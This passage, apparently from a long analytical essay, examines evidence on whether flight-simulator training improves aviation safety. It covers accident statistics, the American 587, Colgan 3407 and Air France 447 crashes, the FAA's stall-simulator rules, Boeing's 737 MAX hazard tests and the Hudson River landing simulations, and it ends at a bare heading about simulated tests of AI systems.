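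But the generations also differ in age and in who flies them, and Airbus, which makes most generation 4 aircraft, benefits from the comparison. Boeing's figures for individual models show a much smaller gap. The original A320 family has had 0.07 fatal hull losses (fatal crashes that wrote off the aircraft) per million departures over its whole service, compared with 0.08 for the Boeing 737-600 to 737-900, which Airbus puts in generation 3. The rival aircraft are similar in size, and many airlines fly them on similar routes. Technology's contribution is therefore uncertain too, so nobody can calculate the simulators' share by subtracting everything else.

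There may be no single correct share of the fall in accidents to credit to simulator training. A terrain warning saves the aircraft only if the pilots pull up at once, which they practise in a simulator. Suppose that warnings alone would cut 100 accidents to 60, practice alone would cut them to 90, and the two together would cut them to 30. Practice then prevents 10 accidents if it comes first and 30 if the warnings are already there. The effect of crew coordination courses is also hard to separate from that of simulators. NASA helped airlines develop both these courses and line-oriented simulator training, where crews practise what the courses teach, so comparing accident rates before and after such a programme would measure their combined effect.

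### Comparisons between airlines, regions and kinds of flying

If simulators make pilots safer, groups that use them more should have fewer accidents, other things being equal. A column in the Alabama Gazette (2014) argues similarly that better-trained pilots have fewer accidents, citing figures from Johns Hopkins researchers for 1983 to 1996. Pilot error accounted for 38 per cent of crashes at major airlines, 74 per cent at commuter airlines and 85 per cent in general aviation, which is mostly private and light-aircraft flying.

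That may well be true, but these figures can't show it because they are shares of accidents, not accident rates. The share of a group's accidents attributed to pilot error could rise because its engines failed less often. The shares also depend on who assigns the causes. Boeing's 2001 edition uses investigators' findings on jets destroyed worldwide in 1991–2000. It lists the flight crew as the primary cause in 66 per cent of cases with a known cause.

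Light-aircraft pilots use simulators less than airline pilots do. Scott Sykes of US Aviation Academy, a large flight school, explains in *The Cockpit Is the Worst Classroom We Have* that beginners do much of their repetitive practice in the air because the school's existing simulators are too basic. But simulator use is only one of many differences between the two groups. A private pilot may also fly alone, in a single-engined aircraft, with little automation and no airline dispatcher to cancel the trip in bad weather.

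Accident rates also vary widely between airlines. In 2025, airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, fatal or not, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. Over the five years to 2025, jets at African airlines had 5.37 accidents per million flights, about 38 times the rate of 0.14 at airlines in North Asia. Airline jet pilots normally train in simulators wherever they work, so access to a simulator is unlikely to explain the gap. The quality of the training could explain some of it, as could maintenance, runways and government oversight. IATA does not break its figures down by how crews trained.

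A convincing comparison would follow airlines that flew the same aircraft on similar routes in the same years but moved their training into simulators at different times. The 1980 plan created conditions close to these, because each US airline could choose whether and when to upgrade its simulators. Researchers could compare the change in an airline's accident rate after it switched with the change over the same years at airlines that had not. They would have to account for the possibility that richer airlines both upgraded first and bought newer aircraft.

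The greater obstacle is the number of flights needed. Suppose simulator training cuts fatal accidents by a fifth. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that, researchers would need two groups of equal size, one with the training and one without, with enough flights for about 350 fatal accidents in the group without it. At one fatal accident per million flights, each group would need 350 million flights. Large Western-built jets worldwide had made about 379 million flights in total by the end of 2000. At the current rate reported by IATA, each group would need nearly two billion.

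Flight-data monitoring would avoid this problem for everyday flying, but not for rare emergencies. When the commenter asked the FAA in 2006 for proof that simulator training had reduced accidents, accident counts could therefore hardly have provided it, even if the agency had looked.

The accident rates are a partial answer to the objector who said in 1980 that the FAA had not shown that safety would be maintained. Airlines moved nearly all of their experienced pilots' training from aircraft to simulators, and fatal accidents kept getting rarer. If simulators had left pilots badly unprepared for the real aircraft, the rate would probably have risen as the practice spread. But improvements in aircraft and warning systems could easily have hidden a smaller harm, such as a 10% increase in one type of accident. Investigators are more likely to find a harm of that size by examining individual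 crashes.

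## Accidents linked to wrong or missing simulator training

Accident investigators can reconstruct what a crew did second by second and compare it with what the crew had practised. After the 2001 crash of American Airlines Flight 587, they concluded that a simulator exercise might have taught the pilot something false. In the 2009 crashes of Colgan Air Flight 3407 and Air France Flight 447, the pilots got into full stalls their training had not prepared them for.

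### American Airlines Flight 587

On 12 November 2001 an Airbus A300-600 took off from New York for Santo Domingo behind a Boeing 747. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) describes how the Airbus twice met the 747's wake, the turbulent air behind a large aircraft. The first encounter was minor. At the second, 15 seconds later, the Airbus was already banked 23 degrees to the left, and the wake alone would have rolled it about 10 degrees further.

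The first officer, who was flying, turned the control wheel sharply to the right and pressed the right rudder pedal. Over the next six and a half seconds he pushed the pedals fully one way and then the other, until the tail fin broke off. All 260 people aboard and five on the ground died.

The rudder, the hinged rear part of the tail fin, swings the nose left or right. The aircraft then moves partly sideways through the air, which is called sideslip, and this makes it roll. Because the roll comes late, a pilot who tries to level the wings with the pedals can easily misjudge what the aircraft is doing and overcorrect. On Flight 587, the first officer's pedal reversals built up the sideslip until the load on the fin was about twice the maximum its designers expected in service. The fin broke, although it was stronger than the regulations required. If the first officer had stopped pushing the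 pedals at any time before it broke, the aircraft would have steadied itself.

Airline pilots rarely use much rudder except to line up for a crosswind landing or to keep straight after an engine failure, and they do both at low speed. The investigators therefore looked into where this pilot might have learned to use it in wake turbulence.

### The airline's upset exercise

American Airlines started its Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program in 1996, after a review of ten years of airliner accidents found that loss of control was the leading cause. Airline pilots at that time generally had no practice recovering from an upset, in which the aircraft pitches or banks far beyond normal.

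In one simulator exercise, the instructor told the pilots they were taking off behind a heavy jet and warned them about its wake. The instructor then pressed a button, and the aircraft rolled about 10 degrees one way and past 90 degrees the other. To make sure it rolled that far, the simulator disabled the pilot's wheel and pedals until the bank reached 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed, then restored control over 1.3 seconds. Nobody told the pilots about this, but instructors commonly told them to react quickly.

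A wake is very unlikely to do this to a large airliner. In pilots' reports from 1988 to 1999, wakes usually banked such aircraft by 30 degrees or less, and never by more than 60. In the exercise, pressing a rudder pedal also had no effect at first, and the simulator did not reproduce the large sideslip and sideways force that would build up in the aircraft. A pilot could learn to push the controls to their limits and wait for a response, which worked in the simulator but could be dangerous in the air.

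Investigators had six pilots fly the exercise in December 2002. On the first attempt, all six turned the wheel fully and added rudder. They then tried set combinations, ranging from partial wheel with no rudder to full wheel and full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees for every combination, so the exercise gave the pilots almost no feedback on how much control was enough. The simulator's pedals also moved too far, because the software made the simulated control cables too stretchy. At 240 knots, a pedal in the aircraft should stop after 7.9 degrees, but the pilots pushed the simulator's pedal to between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees.

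The airline said the exercise stayed within the range of valid data and used the manufacturers' aerodynamic tables unchanged. Even if that is right, an accurate flight model could not make the training realistic while the exercise was overriding it. Qualification tests check that a simulator responds to the controls as the aircraft does, so they would not detect an exercise that switches off that response.

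In May 1997 one of American's managers warned in writing that it was "exceptionally dangerous" to teach the rudder as the main way to control roll at high angles of attack, and that the simulators were "very likely" to give pilots false confidence. That August, Boeing, Airbus and the FAA jointly called the programme "excellent" but objected to its "excessive emphasis" on the rudder. American answered that it did not teach pilots to use the rudder first or on its own, and in its training video it told them to apply small amounts smoothly. The classroom advice was more careful than some critics have implied, but in the simulator a pilot who ignored it did about as well as one who followed it.

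### How far was the training to blame?

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the loss of the fin under loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It named the design of the rudder system and elements of the airline's programme as contributing factors. It found only that the simulator exercise "could have" given the first officer an exaggerated idea of what wakes do, made him associate them with aggressive recoveries, and led him to use the controls in ways that would have surprising effects in flight.

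The pilot flying Flight 587 had done this simulator training four times. In the simulator, the controls had no effect at first, but on Flight 587 the aircraft rolled as soon as he used them. The exercise also included a small roll one way followed by a violent roll the other way. He may therefore have mistaken the effect of his own inputs for that of the wake, and pushed the opposite pedal to counter it.

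A captain who flew with the first officer in 1997 gave the most direct evidence of a link. The captain remembered that the first officer responded to a wake in a Boeing 727 with rapid, full, alternating rudder, then insisted that the programme had taught him to use the rudder that way. But the first officer took the classroom course in March 1997 and did not have his first simulator session in the programme until November. The NTSB dates the 727 flight only to 1997, so he may have formed the habit before he tried the exercise in the simulator. The board also found that he tended to overreact to wakes. Other pilots also used the rudder in 11 of 33 upsets reported to NASA's confidential system, most of them caused by wakes.

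The A300-600's rudder pedals made the mistake easier. They can move less as the speed rises. At 240 knots a pedal hit its stop after about 30 per cent of the movement available on the ground, and nobody had taught the pilots this. The first officer could have believed he was using a third of the available rudder when he was using all of it. At 250 knots the pedals were also the lightest to press of any airliner the investigators compared.

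The staff's draft listed the training first among the contributing factors. The majority moved the rudder design above it, and two of the five board members objected. The dissenters pointed out that the rudder had caused no trouble in 16 million hours until a pilot from this programme flew it. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because in most of those hours pilots would have had no reason to use the rudder hard at high speed. The training may have encouraged pilots to use the rudder in a way it wasn't designed for, and the light pedals then made that use more dangerous. The two factors' shares of the blame can't be measured separately.

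Investigators therefore treat Flight 587 as a possible case of negative training, which leaves a pilot worse prepared than no training would. The NTSB suggested that simulators without motion, or even simple computer displays, might be better for teaching pilots about upsets because they carry "less danger of introducing incorrect information". A diagram can show that rudder causes sideslip and sideslip causes roll, without giving pilots a false feel for how the aircraft responds.

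American changed its exercise, which no longer involves a heavy jet ahead. The instructor now puts the simulator into an upset, freezes it, discusses the situation and then lets the pilot recover. Other airlines had similar problems, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter asking the FAA for national guidance on upset training.

### Two stalls in 2009

In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, even if the aircraft is already descending.

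Colgan Air Flight 3407, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop, was approaching Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009. The FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400* explains that the crew lowered the landing gear and reduced thrust, and the speed kept falling. The control column began to shake to warn of a coming stall, and the captain pulled it back. An automatic stick pusher then pushed the column forward to lower the nose, but he overrode it. The crash killed all 49 people aboard and one on the ground.

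Colgan's pilots had practised "approach to stall", in which they began the recovery at the first warning and tried to lose as little height as possible. The NTSB noted that this followed standard industry practice. But the pilots knew the exercise was coming, and it did not involve the autopilot disconnecting or cover a full stall. Trying to lose as little height as possible was also wrong for a full stall, because it gives a pilot a reason not to push the nose down.

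NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022), an extract from the accident report, concludes that such training "did not fully prepare the flight crew for an unexpected stall" in this aircraft and left out the actions needed to recover from a full stall. Missing practice does not fully explain the accident, though, because the captain had been taught how to respond to the shaking column. According to Defense Daily's *Crew Errors Led to Fatal Colgan Air Crash*, the investigators found that his inputs did not match his training and were consistent with startle and confusion. He also failed to recognise the stick pusher's action as a proper step in the recovery. A simulator demonstration of the pusher might have helped him recognise this, and the board recommended one for all pilots of aircraft with the device.

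Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. The A330's computers normally keep it from stalling, but they lost airspeed data when the speed probes became blocked. The autopilot disconnected, one of the co-pilots raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled. The FAA cites the crash as an example of stall protection failing when a crew needed it.

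French investigators concluded that the crew never recognised the stall and so never made the inputs that could have ended it. The co-pilots had not been trained to handle an approach to stall, or to recover from a stall, by hand at high altitude, and they had not practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. The investigators called for exercises in both, for more surprise in training and for simulators that reproduce abnormal situations better.

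Airlines could have provided much of the missing practice in the simulators they already had. An instructor could disconnect the autopilot without warning or remove the airspeed reading at cruising altitude. Full stalls were harder to practice, because the simulator might not behave like the aircraft during the recovery.

### Why simulators were unreliable beyond the stall

In 1996, an Airborne Express crew deliberately slowed a DC-8 towards a stall on a test flight and failed to recover. All six people aboard died. The NTSB blamed the crew's control inputs and the airline's arrangements for test flights, but it also listed the company simulator's poor reproduction of the aircraft's stall as a contributing factor.

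Most Level C and D simulators had flight-test recordings up to the stall, but the FAA says the tests focused on stall speed, with little attention to how the aircraft handled after the stall warning. *Gearing Up For 2019* (Rosenkrans, 2015) quotes the agency as saying that many full flight simulators lacked the data needed for full-stall training.

Test crews can gather only limited data in a stall without taking serious risks. Some test aircraft carry a tail parachute to pull them out of a stall, but if the crew uses it, the recording no longer shows how the aircraft recovers without it. On aircraft with stall protection, manufacturers may also avoid flying a full stall with the protection switched off.

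More flights would not remove all the uncertainty. In a stall, air separates from the wing unsteadily, and small differences in speed, weight or the setting of the control surfaces can change how the aircraft behaves. The same aircraft may drop its left wing in one stall and its right wing in the next. Engineers therefore cannot require a simulator's stall to match a single recording closely, as they do for a take-off.

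### The new simulator standard

In 2010, Congress responded to the Colgan crash with a law requiring US airlines to train pilots to recognise, avoid and recover from stalls and upsets. The FAA wrote the training rules in 2013 and gave airlines until 12 March 2019 to comply. Under these rules, pilots practise full stalls, stick-pusher activation, upset recovery and manual flying with unreliable airspeed. Rosenkrans reports that they repeat the exercises every 24 or 36 months.

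The 2016 amendment to Part 60 requires simulators used for full-stall training to model the aircraft to at least 10 degrees of angle of attack beyond the stall. They must also show instructors the angle of attack, the pilot's control inputs and whether the simulator is still within the range of its data. The FAA estimated that upgrading existing simulators for the new training would cost $72.7 million.

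The simulator manufacturer CAE objected to the 10-degree requirement, arguing that a pilot who recovers properly reduces the angle of attack at once. But the training is meant for pilots who may not do so. The Colgan aircraft stalled at about 14 degrees and reached about 27, 13 degrees beyond the stall. The FAA kept the limit at 10 because the Colgan aircraft exceeded it only after the captain had repeatedly resisted the stick pusher. An instructor should stop the exercise well before then.

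Engineers may fill gaps in flight data with calculations and with data from sources other than the manufacturer. The FAA first called the result "type representative" and later required behaviour "sufficiently exemplar of the airplane being simulated" for pilots to complete the training. In practice, the simulator has to reproduce the particular aircraft's warning signs of a stall, such as heavy shaking or weaker response to the controls. After the stall, it has to behave as that aircraft typically does, but it does not have to predict exactly what will happen each time.

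For example, if an aircraft tends to drop a wing when it stalls, the FAA says the simulator should roll too, but it doesn't matter whether it rolls 10 degrees left or 20 degrees right. The roll matters because pilots must learn to reduce the angle of attack before they try to level the wings. Most of the pilots in Landman's experiment failed to do this when the stall surprised them.

The aircraft manufacturer Dassault warned that a model extended beyond the available data could behave very differently from the aircraft, and that flight recordings might not exist for some kinds of stall. In response, the FAA stopped requiring measured tests of existing simulators for stalls in a turn and at cruise, and left an expert pilot to judge those stalls instead. A model's supplier can also declare its limits, so that the simulator is used only for certain stalls. When the training company FlightSafety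 asked about liability for inadequate models, the FAA said that simulators already relied on engineering judgement away from their test points, and that this had worked well. That experience is less reassuring for stalls, because the aircraft's behaviour can change abruptly.

A pilot who has stalled the real aircraft, or another aircraft covered by the same type rating, must judge the simulator's stall model. Stalls in another simulator do not count as experience, since a pilot relying on them could approve one unproven model because it felt like another. The FAA can make exceptions if no suitable pilot is available, as may happen with aircraft long out of production.

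Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues tested several stall models in the FAA's Boeing 737-800 simulator and published the results in 2014. According to the FAA, they found that a model built by calculation could support stall training effectively if an expert pilot had evaluated it thoroughly. Ten test pilots who had stalled a real 737 all stressed that it was important for the simulator to shake strongly as the stall developed. Airlines sometimes turn this shaking down to protect the equipment, but the researchers made it 2.5 times stronger and flew about 700 stalls in five weeks with no reported damage.

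The study supports the decision to accept models without complete flight data, because the test pilots could compare the simulator with the aircraft from memory. It does not show that airline pilots trained on such a model will recover from a real stall. The FAA's definition of "exemplar" has a similar weakness, because it depends on whether the simulator is good enough to meet the training objectives, which experts can judge but no one has measured in flight.

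The NTSB suggested after Flight 587 that simpler devices might be safer, which differs from the FAA's approach. After the later Colgan crash, the board called for realistic full-stall models in simulators. Both positions make sense. A simple display can explain a stall, but it cannot let a pilot feel the shaking, push against the column and watch the altitude fall. However, if a full simulator gets these cues wrong, it will teach the error more convincingly than a diagram would.

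### Has the training made stalls less deadly?

There is no direct evidence yet that the new training has prevented accidents. US passenger airlines had no fatal stall in the ten years between the Colgan crash and the deadline, so a similar period without one afterwards would be weak evidence that the training works. If airlines averaged one such crash every ten years without the training, they would still have a 37 per cent chance of having none in a given ten years.

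Landman's experiment is somewhat encouraging, because every pilot recovered from the surprise stall. But they had only just practised, whereas an airline pilot may have to remember the technique for up to three years. A useful study would measure how quickly the skill fades by giving crews an unannounced simulator stall at different intervals after training.

Accident reports are better than accident statistics at explaining how training can fail. For Flight 587, investigators could replay the exercise, measure the pedals and trace how a habit that worked in the simulator would put loads on the fin in flight. For Colgan, they could compare the captain's actions with the stalls he had practised. These details gave the FAA and the airlines specific faults to correct, which statistics could not have done.

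But investigators mostly see the flights that ended badly. American had more than 10,000 pilots, and an accident report cannot show how many of them learned from the exercise to use the rudder dangerously hard but never met a wake that triggered the habit. It also cannot show how many pilots recovered from an upset because of the same programme.

Recordings from ordinary flights could help answer this. After Flight 587, the NTSB asked the FAA to require airlines to report any flight whose vertical or sideways acceleration exceeded a set limit. Hard use of the rudder can exceed such a limit even when the fin holds. If airlines also compared how often this happened before and after a change in upset training, they could find a harmful exercise without waiting for a crash.

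## Simulator tests of aircraft designs and assumed pilot reactions

Manufacturers also use simulators to test how dangerous a fault in a new aircraft would be. Engineers simulate the fault, a pilot tries to cope with it, and the result helps determine how much protection the design needs. That result depends on which pilots take part and how fully the test reproduces the fault. Boeing's tests of the 737 MAX were weak in both respects, and two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people.

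### How engineers rate a failure

To get a design certified, a manufacturer carries out a functional hazard assessment, listing the ways the aircraft's systems could fail and rating each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A major failure makes the aircraft harder to control, removes a back-up or adds to the crew's workload. A catastrophic failure would probably kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

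The rating determines how much the manufacturer must do to guard against the failure through design, crew procedures or training. Under FAA guidance, for example, the failure of a single part should never cause a catastrophe. If engineers rate a failure as only major, they can accept a design that depends on one sensor.

The severity rating of a failure often depends on how the crew responds. If an electric motor starts pushing the nose down, switching it off within seconds limits the problem to about a minute of extra work, but pilots who respond more slowly may lose the aircraft. Engineers therefore have to assume how quickly and how well airline crews will respond. A pilot then handles the failure in an engineering simulator, a device built for design work, and judges how severe it is.

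In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) presented to the US Senate the agency's report ASR-19-01, which examined Boeing's assumptions about pilots' reactions. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the controls and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act at once to remove any extra force on the control column and would follow memorised emergency procedures. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and FAA rules and guidance allowed them.

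FAA guidance also presumes that pilots will recognise and deal with a runaway stabiliser within four seconds, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In this failure, a motor drives the stabiliser, a tail surface, towards its limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, found no studies to support the FAA's reaction times. The assumptions date back decades, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), and accidents show that pilots may take much longer. In Landman's experiment, surprised pilots took about four seconds just to make their first control movement.

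### The software on the 737 MAX

The MAX is a 737 with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS moved the stabiliser, which pilots also adjust, or trim, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column.

MCAS operated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If a sensor near the nose showed too high an angle of attack, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, so a single faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly.

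This happened on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. It happened again on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew used the trim switches to cancel nearly all of these movements, but only partly cancelled the last few.

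### A slow reaction in 2012

Boeing had tested a version of this failure in a simulator in 2012. Two of its test pilots faced a runaway stabiliser during a wind-up turn, in which the pilot keeps tightening the turn. One, helped by a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch, which disconnects the trim motor, and found the failure catastrophic because by then the aircraft was going too fast to bring back under control.

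An engineer asked colleagues whether to rate the failure as hazardous, on the grounds that pilots who knew the system would react fast enough, or as catastrophic, on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

Boeing rated the failure as hazardous. Six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 record that pilots typically reacted in about four seconds, given training and teamwork, and that a reaction slower than ten seconds was catastrophic. Boeing has found no record that it showed any of these documents to the FAA, and it maintained that the rules did not require it to. The two executives who led the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they had not known about the slow reaction.

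Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as hazardous in a wind-up turn, which is an unusual manoeuvre, and one level lower, as major, in the normal range of flight. The major rating applied to the failure in the crashes. Even a hazardous rating should have ruled out relying on a single sensor, according to Gates, Miletich and colleagues in the Seattle Times.

The session tested only two pilots, so the true share of pilots who would react too slowly could have been anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the share was below 1 per cent, Boeing would have had to test about 300 pilots and have all of them react in time. It would have been easier to change the design so that a slow reaction did less harm. Boeing did this after the crashes by making MCAS use both sensors and preventing it from activating repeatedly.

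The MCAS on the aircraft that crashed was also stronger than the one Boeing first designed. The original worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Pilots tried the new version in a motion simulator, and Boeing left the hazard rating unchanged. Boeing later acknowledged to the FAA that it had not repeated several other tests after the change.

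In June 2016 an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. Another answered, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also decided that repeated activation would be no worse than a single one. That is true only if the pilot fully cancels each movement. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot takes back only 1.5, the stabiliser is 3 degrees out of position after three rounds. One engineer foresaw that pilots could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but participants at a review meeting saw no need for a redesign. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that after two activations with no response from the pilot, the column became too heavy to move.

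### What the simulated failure left out

In Boeing's hazard tests, engineers moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have, but did not simulate a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the sensor fault also affected other systems, as Sumwalt explained to the Senate.

| What the pilots faced | Boeing's simulator test | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Trim wheel turning, nose dropping, column getting heavier | Yes | Yes |
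| Column shaking to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
| Alert that the two airspeed readings disagree | No | Yes |
| Alert that the two altitude readings disagree | No | Yes |

The control column began to shake around lift-off, so the crews were already dealing with a false stall warning and conflicting instruments when MCAS first moved the stabiliser and the trim wheel started to turn. The false warning was especially unhelpful because pilots respond to a stall by lowering the nose, and MCAS was already lowering it too far.

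The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not evaluated how these alerts together would affect a pilot's choice of procedure. The NTSB compared the two accident flights with the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault and landed safely. The three crews responded differently, and none as Boeing had assumed. On the flight that landed, the captain used the cutout switches, but only after several activations. He then switched the motor back on, saw the problem return and cut the motor off again. That flight supports Boeing's view that the existing procedure could deal with the failure, but not its assumption about how soon a crew would start the procedure.

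The FAA had known about this kind of problem since at least 1996, when one of its teams warned that the variety of alerts in some aircraft could make it hard for a crew to find the main failure. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found no way to estimate how likely pilots were to make mistakes with a particular design. After the MAX crashes, the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that a failure could trigger, and to develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots.

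### Three faults with different remedies

Boeing's scenario left out warnings that the real failure would set off, so even a typical airline crew would have found the test easier. Engineers could have included them by giving the simulator a false sensor reading, which would have triggered all the other warnings.

The test pilots were also unrepresentative of the airline pilots flying the MAX. Test pilots evaluate failures as part of their job and expect them during a session, while most airline pilots flying the MAX had never heard of MCAS. Even if Boeing had added the missing alerts, the results with the same pilots would probably still have been too favourable.

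The remaining problem was that Boeing failed to act on the slow reaction in 2012, and a better simulator would not have solved that. The session produced a useful warning even though it simplified the failure and used expert pilots. If a professional test pilot can lose the aircraft, some airline pilots probably will too. Boeing based its rating on a typical reaction, but the slowest pilots matter more than typical ones when a slow reaction could kill everyone aboard.

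In December 2019, while preparing to return the grounded MAX to service, Boeing ran trials with more representative pilots. Crews from Southwest, American, United and Aeromexico flew in an engineering simulator, according to The Air Current's *Simulators at the center of Boeing's future put spotlight on systemic issues*. Some did not follow the checklists, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Fought Lion Air On Proposed MAX Simulator Training Requirement*. Claims Journal (2020) describes a letter in which the FAA listed multiple mistakes these crews made when handling failures like those in the crashes, and said more tests were needed. The crashes and MCAS were well known by then, so unprepared crews in 2018 would probably have found the same failures even harder to handle.

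### Simulator training and the trim wheel

From early in the programme, Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX after a computer-based course, with no simulator session. This would save airlines money. Boeing's managers also argued that it was safer for the two aircraft to feel alike, because some pilots would fly both.

In 2015 FAA training specialists objected that the MAX had six new systems that might require more training, some of it in a simulator. MCAS was not among the six. After flight tests in 2016, the FAA accepted the computer-based course. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that these specialists did not know Boeing had strengthened MCAS in March 2016. Boeing says that it repeatedly told the FAA about the wider operating range, and that FAA staff saw the new version during flight tests.

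Hours after Boeing's leaders approved the stronger MCAS, Mark Forkner, its chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed. The omission undermined the case for the lower rating in 2012, which had relied partly on pilots knowing about the system.

When foreign airlines considered adding simulator sessions in 2017, Forkner pressed them not to. Such sessions might not have prepared the Lion Air crew anyway, because an instructor who had never heard of MCAS would have had no reason to simulate its failure.

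The training simulators also had a fault that mattered for this emergency. After cutting off the trim motor, pilots have to move the stabiliser by turning a cockpit wheel by hand. At high speed, with the stabiliser far out of position, air loads on the tail can make the wheel very hard to turn. In May 2019 Boeing disclosed that it had corrected software in MAX training simulators that understated the force needed to turn the wheel in some conditions. Pilots who practised in them could have expected the real wheel to turn more easily than it did. Qualification tests check a simulator only at certain points, so they can miss an error like this.

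The Ethiopian pilots had used the cutout switches, as Boeing's procedure required. AVweb's *Rollercoaster Technique Could Have Helped 737 MAX Crews* says they may then have been unable to turn the manual trim wheel, based on later simulator runs by a US crew. The flight recorder showed the electric trim working again about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the pilots had turned the motor back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

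Some earlier 737 pilots had practised for a jammed wheel. The Air Current's *Vestigal design issue clouds 737 Max crash investigations* describes a technique from the early 1980s called the "roller coaster". Pilots eased off the column to reduce the load on the tail, then turned the wheel. One pilot recalled practising it in a simulator.

On 7 January 2020, after the trials with airline crews, Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots before the aircraft returned to service.

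### Was the fault in the aircraft or the simulator?

In October 2019 the public learned of messages that Forkner had sent a colleague in November 2016, after MCAS seemed to "run rampant" in a simulator session. The messages looked like evidence that Boeing had known of the danger two years before the first crash. Boeing denied suppressing any such evidence and said the simulator had not been working properly.

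Gates's *Boeing's defense of 737 Max's flight-control system stands up* cites three sources who agreed with Boeing, two of whom had inside knowledge. The simulator was still months from FAA certification and had many technical problems, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing 737 MAX test pilot grappled with simulator flaws, too*.

Boeing's explanation is probably right, but the simulators continued to have problems. In early 2018 a Boeing employee counted 180 discrepancy reports on the MAX simulator at London Gatwick, and another complained that the schedule left no time for corrections. Boeing later said these problems came early in the simulators' service and that all the simulators now worked effectively. When a simulator has that many known faults, engineers can easily mistake a real problem with the aircraft for another simulator fault.

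### The Hudson River simulations

Assumed reaction times also matter when investigators use a simulator to judge what a crew could have done. In January 2009, geese flew into both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, soon after take-off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived.

The NTSB wanted to know whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. In April 2009 it had pilots fly the same situation in an Airbus engineering simulator in France. The pilots knew what was coming and turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed. Investigators discarded five of the 20 runs because of poor data or simulator faults. These are the results of the rest:

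| Runway | Runs | Successful landings after an immediate turn |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

In one run to LaGuardia's runway 13, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the failure and decide what to do. That landing failed. The NTSB's report does not make clear whether this run is one of the seven in the table.

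News outlets reported the results differently. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) opened by saying that tests showed Sullenberger could have made it back safely. CBS News noted that he would have had to decide immediately, without knowing whether he would succeed. Airbus said a return was technically feasible but the pilots had made the right decision.

Prepared pilots who turned back immediately still failed in seven of 15 runs, so one failed run with a delay is weak evidence that the delay mattered. The flight data strengthen the case. After hitting the birds, the aircraft climbed to about 3,060 feet, then descended to about 1,650 feet in the next 40 seconds. It was also heading away from LaGuardia when the engines failed. If an attempt to return had failed, the aircraft could have crashed in Manhattan. The NTSB concluded that landing on the river gave the best chance of survival.

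The crew's training had not covered an emergency like this. Airbus had designed the checklist for dual-engine failures above 20,000 feet. In the airline's simulator exercise, the engines failed at 25,000 feet and at least one always restarted, so pilots never had to land without power.

The investigators also tested an assumption behind the A320's certification for landing on water. Airbus assumed the fuselage would stay mostly intact, which required the aircraft to be descending at an angle of only about half a degree when it touched the water. Nobody had checked whether pilots could do this without engine power. Only one of 12 usable simulator runs met the target. An Airbus test pilot flew it, approaching fast and levelling off a few feet above the water until the aircraft settled. In the other 11, the aircraft came down at 1.5 to 3.6 degrees, compared with 3.4 degrees on the real flight.

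These pilots were fully briefed, flew in simulated daylight and faced no real danger to distract them, so an airline crew in a real emergency would probably do worse. In 2010, nine years before its report on the MAX, the NTSB asked the FAA and EASA to require manufacturers to show that pilots could meet such targets "without the use of exceptional skill or strength".

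## Experiments on how realistic simulated tests of AI systems are

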